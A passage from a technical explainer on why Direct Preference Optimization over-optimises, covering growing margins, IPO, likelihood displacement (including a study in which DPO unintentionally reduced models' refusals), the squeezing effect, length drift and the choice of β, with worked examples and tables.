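| 4 | 2.90 | 29.0 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 3.62 | 36.2 | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 4.34 | 43.4 | 0.013 | 0.01 |

If the true preference rate is 80%, the pair's margin should be 1.39. It is already above that in the first row and reaches about three times that value by the last row, while the loss falls throughout.

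The same pattern holds for many pairs at once, under similar assumptions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, which DPO also uses, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). They assumed that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Under gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate, the weights grow in proportion to $\log t$, every margin goes to infinity, and the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result on logarithmic growth to larger fixed learning rates.

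Growing margins are mostly harmless in an ordinary classifier. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs and saw its validation loss rise from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at the end, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Only the sign of a margin decides which class the classifier picks, so larger margins don't change its answers. DPO computes its margins from the probabilities the model assigns to text, so larger margins change the model's behaviour even if the ranking of every pair stays the same.

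### Why the rejected response does most of the moving

A gap of 30 could come from raising the probability of the chosen response, lowering that of the rejected one, or both. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that training relies on lowering the probability of the rejected response, because the probability of the chosen one cannot exceed 1, while that of the rejected one can keep approaching 0, which lowers its log-probability without limit.

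The log-probability of a whole response is usually far below its maximum of zero. A chosen response at −120 could in principle rise by 120, far more than any gap in the table. Individual tokens can reach the limit sooner. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.9, raising it to 1 would add only 0.1 to its log-probability, whereas reducing it to 0.001 would subtract 6.8.

The size of the updates has the same asymmetry. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Changing one token's score by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes its log-probability by about $(1-p)\,\varepsilon$, where $p$ is its current probability. Raising the score of a token in the chosen response therefore has almost no effect once the token is nearly certain, while lowering the score of a rare token in the rejected response reduces its log-probability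 by almost the full $\varepsilon$. SFT on the chosen responses strengthens the asymmetry by making their tokens more probable before DPO begins.

Another common argument for the asymmetry is less convincing, because the two responses' log-probabilities have equal weight in the gradient that training uses. *3D-Properties* (2024) differentiates the loss with respect to the responses' probabilities and finds that the gradient for the rejected response is larger by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one. With log-probabilities of −115 and −128, that ratio is about 440,000. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and for the same change in log-probability, the rejected response's probability changes 440,000 times less than the chosen response's, which cancels the larger gradient.

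The probability of the rejected response does not always fall, because both responses depend on the same parameters. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that an update that makes the chosen response more likely can also make a similar rejected response more likely. An update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely, which is one cause of likelihood displacement.

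Yang and colleagues link the growing length of DPO models' answers to the suppression of rejected responses. A rejected response has good features as well as bad ones, and one of the good ones is the marker that ends the text. If training makes that marker less probable, the model keeps writing. This may have contributed to the longer responses on HH, along with the length bias that Park and colleagues blamed.

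### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to give the gap a finite target. It replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that a judge prefers response $y$ to a random response from the source of the data. IPO's objective is to maximise the average of $g(y)$ minus β times the KL divergence. This is the original RLHF objective with $g$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

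$$\pi^{*}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{g(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Write $H$ for the log-ratio of one response minus that of another. Taking logarithms and subtracting cancels the normalising constant, leaving

$$H^{*}(y,y')=\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\beta}$$

Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the best gap cannot exceed $1/\beta$. The natural loss is the squared difference between the model's gap and the best gap, but $g$ is unknown. Azar and colleagues prove that a single recorded verdict, 1 if the judge preferred $y$ and 0 otherwise, can replace $g(y)-g(y')$ without changing the optimum, provided that both responses are independent samples from the same source.

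Every pair can enter the loss in both orders. With the chosen response first, the target is $1/\beta$. With the rejected one first, the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(H-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+H^2\Big]=\Big(H-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

where $H$ is now the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The last term is a constant, so IPO trains every pair towards a gap of $1/(2\beta)$. If the gap becomes larger than that, the loss pushes it back down.

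Rafailov et al. (2024) wrote the IPO loss as $(\beta H-1)^2$, which puts the target gap at $1/\beta$, twice that of the original IPO loss at the same β. The table below compares the best gaps for a pair whose true preference rate is 80%.

| Loss | β = 0.1, many verdicts | β = 0.1, one verdict | β = 0.5, many verdicts | β = 0.5, one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.9 | Infinite | 2.8 | Infinite |
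| IPO, original scaling | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| IPO, as scaled by Rafailov and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 1.2 | 2 |

Having one verdict instead of many still exaggerates the preference under IPO, but only by a factor of 1.67.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target may be too small to correct the reference model's mistakes. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the chosen response and −118 to the rejected one. Training must then raise the chosen response by more than 2 relative to the rejected one to make it the more probable. At β = 0.5, IPO's target is a relative increase of only 1, so a model with zero loss on this pair still favours the rejected response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that IPO, like DPO, doesn't limit how far the log-probabilities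 of the two responses can move together from their reference values.

### How much of an early decline can this explain?

The argument about infinite margins applies only when a model trains repeatedly on the same preferences. In the toy problem of Azar and colleagues, DPO ran for 18,000 steps with nine samples each, so it processed each of the three preferences about 54,000 times. But in the Reddit experiments, most of the weakly regularised 6.9B runs peaked before training repeated any pair.

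During the first epoch, each pair comes with a new label, so the average update follows the loss over the whole population of pairs and judges, including judges who would disagree with that label. If the model treats a group of pairs as alike and judges split 80 to 20 on them, the opposing labels balance at a margin of 1.39, just as they would for one pair with many labels. The best margin is infinite only when the choices are fully predictable, for example if every chosen response has a style that no rejected one has. The false certainty from labelling each pair once becomes a problem mainly from the second epoch onward, when the model sees the same labels again.

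*Zephyr* ranked every training pair correctly after one epoch. Its chat scores improved for two more epochs, even though further training could keep widening all the margins. Its learning-rate schedule would have limited this growth somewhat. When the learning rate changes, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces time in the single-pair model, and three epochs have three times the sum of one. The single-pair model therefore predicts an extra margin of about $\ln 3$, or 1.1. At β = 0.1, this adds 11 to the log-ratio gap, so considerable extra widening may do no visible harm.

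The optimiser could make the margin grow faster than the single-pair model predicts. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so partly offsets their shrinking. If it offset the shrinking completely, the margin would grow by the same amount at every step instead of with the logarithm of time. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that step sizes which compensate for shrinking gradients greatly speed up convergence in linear models. In a full DPO run, the gradients of newer or harder pairs would keep the recent average up, so the margin probably grows faster than logarithmically but slower than linearly.

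SLiC is the most direct evidence that a decline can occur without an infinite optimum. Its loss is $\max(0,1-m)$, so a pair stops contributing once its margin reaches 1, which is a gap of 10 at β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues found that SLiC still over-optimised and performed much like DPO. IPO did better, even though their scaling gave it the same target gap of $1/\beta$. One difference is that IPO penalises a gap for exceeding the target, while SLiC does not. Under SLiC, training on other pairs can therefore keep widening a gap that is already large enough. This suggests that pulling the gap back towards the target matters more than ceasing to push once the gap reaches it, though the losses also differ in how strongly they push below the target.

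Shared parameters can cause harm even when the optimum is finite. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses models that lack the capacity to represent the true rewards. In these models, DPO produces a compromise that gives more weight to comparisons that appear more often in the data. This can reverse some preferences and even lower the average reward below its level before training. The harm doesn't require repeated pairs or infinite margins, but the result covers only the endpoint of training, not when a run would begin to decline.

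Weak regularisation also allows large changes when the optimal gap is finite. At β = 0.01, the correct gap for an 80% preference is 139, so the loss still pushes at close to full strength when a pair's gap reaches 20 or 30. This fits the early declines in the weakly regularised Reddit runs better than an infinite optimum does. But a large gap is not harmful in itself, and the loss on a pair doesn't determine which other responses gain the probability that the pair loses.

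## Where does the probability go when both responses lose it?

In the first section's example, training raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10. Suppose instead that the chosen response falls by 10, from −120 to −130, and the rejected one by 25, from −118 to −143. At β = 0.1 the margin is 1.5 in both cases, so the loss and the weight of the next update are also the same. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less probable than before training, instead of 150 times more probable.

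The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so other responses must have gained what these two lost. The two alone lost very little, since a log-probability of −120 means a probability of about 10⁻⁵². But a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a token that becomes less likely after certain words becomes less likely in every response that starts with those words. When a chosen response loses probability, many similar responses have usually lost it too, and together they can account for a lot of what the model writes.

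### Many models with the same loss

The log-ratios are +5 and −10 in the first version of the example, and subtracting 15 from both gives the −10 and −25 of the second. The loss doesn't change, and it wouldn't change if we subtracted any other number from both.

Rafailov and colleagues generalise this to a whole dataset. They build a matrix $Q$ with one row for each preference pair and one column for each possible combination of prompt and response. Each row has +1 in the chosen response's column, −1 in the rejected response's column, and 0 everywhere else. If $h$ is the list of all log-ratios, the margins are $\beta Qh$, so adding any $u$ with $Qu=0$ to $h$ leaves every margin unchanged. Many such $u$ exist because $Q$ has far more columns than rows. For the Reddit dataset, $Q$ has 92,000 rows, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹ different 30-token responses.

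If $u$ lowers the probability of responses in the dataset, the probability of other responses must rise to keep the total at 1. Responses that appear in no pair have only zeros in their columns, so the model can raise their probability without increasing the loss. These responses are out-of-distribution: they are unlike anything in the preference data, so we can't tell from that data whether they are good.

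Formally, infinitely many minima of the loss put weight on such responses if two conditions hold. Every prompt must have at least one response outside the dataset, which is true of any real dataset. There must also be a change $u$, confined to responses in the dataset, that leaves every margin unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider this second condition harder to meet and suggest that conflicting preferences could meet it. But a single pair is enough, because lowering the log-probabilities of both responses equally does not change the difference between them. Conflicting labels are instead needed for the DPO loss to have a finite minimum, since without them it keeps falling as the margin grows. Consistent data therefore gives no such minima, but very different models can still have equally low losses.

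Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. The average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at a margin of $m=0$, where it equals 0.693. If the reference model considers $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely, the margin is zero whenever the trained model does so as well. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this, and so do (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). In the limit, so do (0, 0, 1), where the model always gives the one response that nobody judged.

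This proves that the loss permits a bad solution, but not that training would find it. DPO would not change the model at all in this example, because the margin starts at zero and the gradients from the two labels cancel. The proof also assumes that the probability of each response can change independently, whereas in a language model these probabilities depend on shared parameters. The loss has many solutions, and the one a training run approaches depends on the starting model and on how its parameters link one response to another.

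### A toy problem with 27 sequences

To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues used a problem small enough that they could track every possible output. A small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, so its possible outputs form a tree with 27 paths. They first trained the network to imitate three of the paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair consisting of two of those three, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

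Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the pair, where it concentrated on a few. The chosen path often lost probability along with the rejected one. The trends were similar at every β. However, repeated DPO runs at β = 0.1 differed considerably, and in some the chosen path kept much of its probability. One would expect this variation from a loss with many solutions, but it means that no single run is representative.

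The experiment deliberately uses little data, with one preference pair for 27 possible paths, though real datasets cover a far smaller fraction of the possible text. The bigger limitation is that the paths have no meaning, so none is better than another. The experiment therefore shows that probability can move to responses outside the data, but not whether those responses are any good.

### Why similar responses cause trouble

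Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied likelihood displacement in cases where the responses that gain probability have a clear meaning. They call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, a model must agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on just one prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

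| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token at the start | At its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
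| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to other spellings of the chosen token, such as a lower-case "yes". When the two were close in meaning, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, conflicts between training examples or the SFT stage. This experiment used one training example with one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results without SFT and with IPO, so displacement can occur without any of these factors.

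Their explanation depends on how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

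A made-up case with two-dimensional vectors shows how "yes" can profit. Let the vectors be (−3, 1) for "no", (−4, −1) for "never" and (3, 1) for "yes", so that the first coordinate runs from negative to positive answers. "No" minus "never" is (1, 2), which points slightly towards the positive side because "never" is the more strongly negative word. Moving the hidden vector by a tenth of that difference changes the scores by −0.1 for "no", −0.6 for "never" and +0.5 for "yes". If their probabilities were 70%, 10% and 20%, they become 62%, 5% and 32%. "No" is now 11.5 times as likely as "never", up from 7 times, so the loss has improved. But the only answer to gain is "yes". (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which this calculation leaves out.)

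For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of the chosen response and $H^-$ for the corresponding sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, so the theory predicts more displacement. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. For all three models, displacement was more severe in each higher-scoring group than in the one below it. The chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the high-scoring groups and gained some in the low-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of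 edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

The score partly reflects length. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response tends to make $H^-$ larger and the score higher. For example, the score would be $\lVert H^+\rVert^2$ if $H^-$ were twice $H^+$, and $-\tfrac12\lVert H^+\rVert^2$ if it were half of $H^+$. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, so Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score in their next experiment.

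### Losing the ability to refuse

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse harmful requests more reliably. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two responses from each model. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In those pairs, a reward model decided which response was the chosen one.

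After DPO on these pairs, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals on test prompts fell by a similar amount. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop. The chosen refusals had lost probability, and the models complied with some requests for which both original responses had been refusals.

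Two further results tie the damage to similar pairs. Pairs in which both responses were refusals, or neither was, tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone also made refusals rarer. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term also raised them, but by less. However, the filter discards 95% of the pairs, and refusal rates fell again when more than 15% were kept.

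This is the clearest demonstration that displacement can do serious harm, but the case is unusual because the obvious alternative to a refusal is compliance, which is the wrong response. In open-ended conversation, the responses that gain probability may well be as good as those that lose it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there.

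Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, provide weaker but more recent evidence from general chat. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap narrowed, with or without the length correction. They suggest displacement as a likely reason. But two responses with nearly equal ratings may have little wording in common, and their labels are more likely to be wrong, which could by itself lower the win rate. The result supports being careful with closely rated pairs more than it supports a particular explanation.

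### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation, which starts from what happens when training pushes down an unlikely token. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $r$ the rejected token. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of $r$ changes the scores as follows:

$$\Delta z_r=-\eta(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i\ \text{ for every other token}$$

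DPO lowers the rejected token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The other scores rise because the softmax converts scores into probabilities relative to one another, so raising a token's competitors also makes it less probable. Raising the most probable competitor has the largest effect. That token therefore gains probability, including from tokens that had nothing to do with the preference.

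The next table shows this for four tokens and a step of $\eta=1$, which is much larger than a real update. The rejected token is already rare in the first case and is the most likely token in the second.

| Token | Rare rejected token: before | After | Common rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
| B | 8% | 3.7% | 4% | 4.5% |
| C | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.1% |
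| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 90% | 88.6% |

In the first case, the rejected token starts with a probability below 1%, but token A gains almost six percentage points. Most of that gain comes from token B, which loses more than half its probability even though it was not labeled as preferred or rejected. In the second case, all three other tokens gain probability. The effect is thus worst when the rejected response is already improbable, either because another model wrote it or because earlier training has lowered its probability. The effect would therefore grow as a DPO run continues.

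But DPO also pushes the chosen token up. If both tokens follow the same text, this upward push lowers every other score by $\eta p_i$, exactly cancelling the increase caused by pushing the rejected token down. The net change is $+\eta$ for the chosen token, $-\eta$ for the rejected one and zero for the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's doctoral thesis, acknowledges this and credits Razin and colleagues with raising it. The squeezing effect in this simple form cannot explain the one-token experiments, in which the chosen token lost probability even though both tokens followed the same prompt.

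According to the thesis, the cancellation breaks down in longer responses. Once "I think" and "I don't believe" diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the upward and downward pushes no longer act on the same probabilities. The upward pushes also raise many different words across a dataset, whereas the downward ones keep moving probability to whichever word is already most likely. In a toy model with 16 tokens and random sequences, equal numbers of upward and downward pushes made the predictions more concentrated, while upward pushes alone made them flatter. This result makes accumulation plausible but does not prove it, since it comes from a simulation of a much simpler model.

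Ren and Sutherland also looked for the effect in real language models, using Pythia models of up to 2.8B parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8B. They trained each on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text for 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. To find what had become more likely, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response, given the response up to that point. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

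The researchers picked the favourite tokens afresh at each measurement, so the favourites do not form a fixed text, or necessarily a grammatical one. The rise in their probability means the model became much more certain of its next token, whatever that token was. Ren and Sutherland think this can make a model get stuck repeating phrases. The thesis prints examples, including a reply that thanks the user over and over. However, the experiment used eight passes over a small dataset, so it is better evidence about long runs than about a peak within the first epoch.

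They tested the explanation by changing the SFT stage. If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected responses, then training on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO should weaken it. As predicted, other responses lost probability more slowly, and confidence in the most likely tokens rose less. Answer quality also improved. With ChatGPT as the judge, the modified model's answers beat the baseline's 47% of the time before DPO, 65% after two epochs, 69% after four and 67% after six. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figures were 47%, 52%, 60% and 54%. Both models still produced some degenerate text. The modified SFT also gives DPO a different reference model, so the improvement can't be attributed to weaker squeezing alone. The win rates only compare the two models with each other, so they don't show when either began to decline.

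More recent papers extend the theory but differ on how much the rejected response contributes to the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same analysis to models that take images as well as text. It associates squeezing with rejected responses that are too easy, where the loss is already small but the downward push can still be large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the downward updates grow fastest.

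*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that squeezing determines what the model finally writes. It splits the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of the chosen response and the part that lowers the probability of the rejected one, then examines which part moves the model towards the responses it ends up giving on held-out prompts. The chosen part accounted for most of this movement, and the rejected part had no clear effect. If squeezing determined the final responses, the rejected part would probably matter more. The paper also suggests that learning from rejected responses may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

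### Drift towards length

Length is one direction in which the probability can move, and an easy one to measure. Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts from their Reddit models and fitted a regression of each response's log-ratio on its length:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ is the fitted slope and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the log-ratio that length does not explain. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model size and checkpoint and compared $R^2$, the share of the variation in log-ratios that length accounts for. $R^2$ was much higher for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was small. They propose that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the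 reference, relies on the simplest features that separate chosen from rejected responses, such as length.

$R^2$ can be high even if the model has not learned to favour length, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens and its average is positive on text the model writes. If each token contributes 0.1 on average, a response of 50 tokens has a log-ratio of about 5 and one of 150 tokens has about 15, even if the model has no preference between them. The difference between model sizes is more informative than the correlation.

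The budget result also fits poorly with length as the main cause of the decline, because length explained the most at small KL budgets, while over-optimisation was worst at large ones. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation on the Reddit data. It changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, and Rafailov and colleagues thought it might even have made the problem worse. Longer responses are probably the most visible of several symptoms of drift.

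### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

It is tempting to treat any fall in the chosen response's probability as a warning. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO inevitably causes such a fall. The reference model has usually gone through SFT on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble samples from it. If they were exactly that, their average log-ratio would be

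$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average change in log-probability starts at zero and can never rise above it, however training changes the model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and training changes this to 80% and 20%. The first gains 0.47 in log-probability and the second loses 0.92, for an average change of −0.22, even if the first response is much better.

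"Inevitably" is too strong, because chosen responses only approximate samples from the reference model. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, chosen responses gained probability when the two responses in each pair were different enough. But the argument shows that the probability of chosen responses can fall on average while the model improves.

The Reddit runs support this. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the average log-ratio of held-out chosen responses. Win rates rose at first as these responses became less likely, and dropped only after the fall had passed a certain size. The researchers conclude that some loss of likelihood is necessary for improvement. The curves show only that the two occur together, but they do show that win rates don't start to decline when the chosen responses' probability first falls.

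## How much protection does β give?

A higher β usually leaves the model closer to the reference at the end of training, and in the Reddit runs it made over-optimisation less severe. But it can also remove much of the gain from DPO, and it puts no limit on how far the model can move. The effect of β depends on the loss, the learning rate and the length of the run, so a value copied from another recipe may give far more or far less protection than it did there.

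### What β controls in the loss

When judges prefer the chosen response with probability $q$, the best gap $H$ between the two log-ratios is

$$H^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Doubling β therefore halves the best gap, unless each pair has only one verdict, which makes the gap infinite at every β.

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so if both fall by the same amount, the loss does not change, whatever the value of β. DPO has no separate KL penalty to discourage such a fall. A high β keeps the model near the reference only to the extent that small gaps on the dataset's responses coincide with small changes elsewhere.

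Even as a setting for the gap, β combines two quantities. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) writes $\lambda$ for the strength of the KL penalty in the original objective and $s$ for the noise in the judgements, so that a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma((r_w-r_l)/s)$. The reward difference equals $\lambda H$, so $\beta=\lambda/s$. The usual derivation sets $s$ to 1, and the two numbers cannot be determined separately from preference data alone. If one group of judges is half as noisy as another, the same KL penalty corresponds to twice the β. A β of 0.1 can therefore correspond to different KL penalties on two datasets.

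### Distance and quality in the Reddit runs

In the sweep by Rafailov and colleagues, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β under all three losses, but models trained with the same β ended at very different distances from the reference. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from the reference than the larger models did and had low win rates. It also began to over-optimise much sooner than the 6.9B model. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC with the same β, and the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO.

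Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a low β might be risky on text outside the data. A DPO model can be read as giving a value to every unfinished response, which depends on the values $v_i$ it would have after each possible next token $i$:

$$V=\beta\log\sum_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,e^{v_i/\beta}$$

Suppose two tokens are possible and equally likely under the reference model, with values of 0 and 1. Then $V$ is 0.62 at β = 1, 0.93 at β = 0.1 and 0.99 at β = 0.01. At a low β, the token with the highest value determines $V$ almost alone, even if its value is high only because no preference pair contains it. This is an interpretation of the loss, and the study did not measure these values in its trained models.

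The formula fitted to the win rates is $R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. (The paper writes β for $b$, but this is unrelated to the β in the loss.) The formula peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of $e^{2(a/b-1)}$. If $a/b$ were 3, for example, the peak would be at $d=e^2\approx7.4$, or a KL divergence of about 55. With a ratio of 2.5, the KL divergence at the peak would be about 20, and with 3.5 it would be about 148, so small errors in the fitted constants move the peak a long way.

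Missing the peak by a little lowers the score less than this suggests. At a distance of $s$ times $d^*$, the formula gives a fraction $s(1-\log s)$ of the best score. This fraction is 95% at half the KL divergence of the peak, 92% at twice, and 61% at four times.

However, the data don't establish how steep the decline is, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. A quadratic that starts from zero, like the formula, gives a fraction $s(2-s)$ of the peak score, which is 83% at twice the best KL divergence and zero at four times. Both curves also give the untrained reference model a score of zero, although an SFT model already wins some comparisons, so neither should be taken literally at short distances. A developer also can't use the formula to choose β before training a model of that kind, because $a$ and $b$ are estimated from finished runs.

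### What a high β costs

Yang and colleagues tested their own method, which restricts how the weights can change, and also ran ordinary DPO at two values of β. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on three chat benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The scores below are win rates in percent, weighted for length, with average response length in brackets.

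| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 7.54 (842) | 10.75 (1144) | 7.95 (1005) |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 8.70 (1221) | 15.35 (1567) | 12.62 (1436) |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 14.10 (834) | 20.86 (1060) | 17.23 (942) |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 4.15 (790) | 10.19 (1347) | 9.27 (1194) |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 5.40 (1157) | 14.71 (1614) | 10.85 (1470) |
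| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 12.81 (808) | 14.78 (1591) | 13.79 (1390) |

The higher β made the responses shorter in every case, though still longer than the SFT model's. It also lowered every score. For Llama on AlpacaEval 2, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the average length from 1144 to 1005 and the score from 10.75 to 7.95, which removed almost nine tenths of the gain from DPO. It removed only 15% of Mistral's gain on that benchmark, and between 41% and 54% of the gain in the other four cases. These scores come from finished runs, so they don't show whether the models at β = 0.3 were still improving and would have caught up with more training.

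A higher β looks better when a test also measures damage outside the trained behaviour. *Antislop* (2025), which studies repetitive writing by language models, used DPO to train Gemma 3 12B not to produce 1,000 banned items. At β = 1, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the suppression rate was only 74.7%. At 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, quality fell markedly. The paper's own loss function reached a suppression rate of 94.4%, also with less than a 1% drop in quality. The trade-off between learning and quality therefore came from DPO rather than the task, and changing β only shifted the balance between the two.

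### Why a β of 5 can be low

Most of the values so far lie between 0.01 and 1. *SmolTulu* (2024), a small model trained with the pipeline of the open recipe Tülu 3, used β = 5, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same value for OLMo 2 7B. Both used a version of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, $|y|$:

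$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{h_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\beta\,\frac{h_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

If both responses have $L$ tokens, this is the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta/L$ in place of β. A β of 5 is then equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens, 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 500 tokens. For the pair with log-ratios of +5 and −10, at 100 tokens each, the margin would be 0.75, half the margin in ordinary DPO at β = 0.1. A β of 5 is therefore a rather weak constraint for long answers.

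When the two responses differ in length, no single ordinary β is equivalent to a length-normalised one. With 100 tokens in the chosen response and 200 in the rejected one, a length-normalised β of 5 weights the first log-ratio by 0.05 and the second by 0.025. The loss therefore depends on more than the gap between the log-ratios. Lowering both by 50 would reduce the margin by 1.25 and raise the loss, so training would discourage that change. If the rejected response were the shorter one, the same shift would raise the margin and lower the loss, so length normalisation does not always protect against drift.

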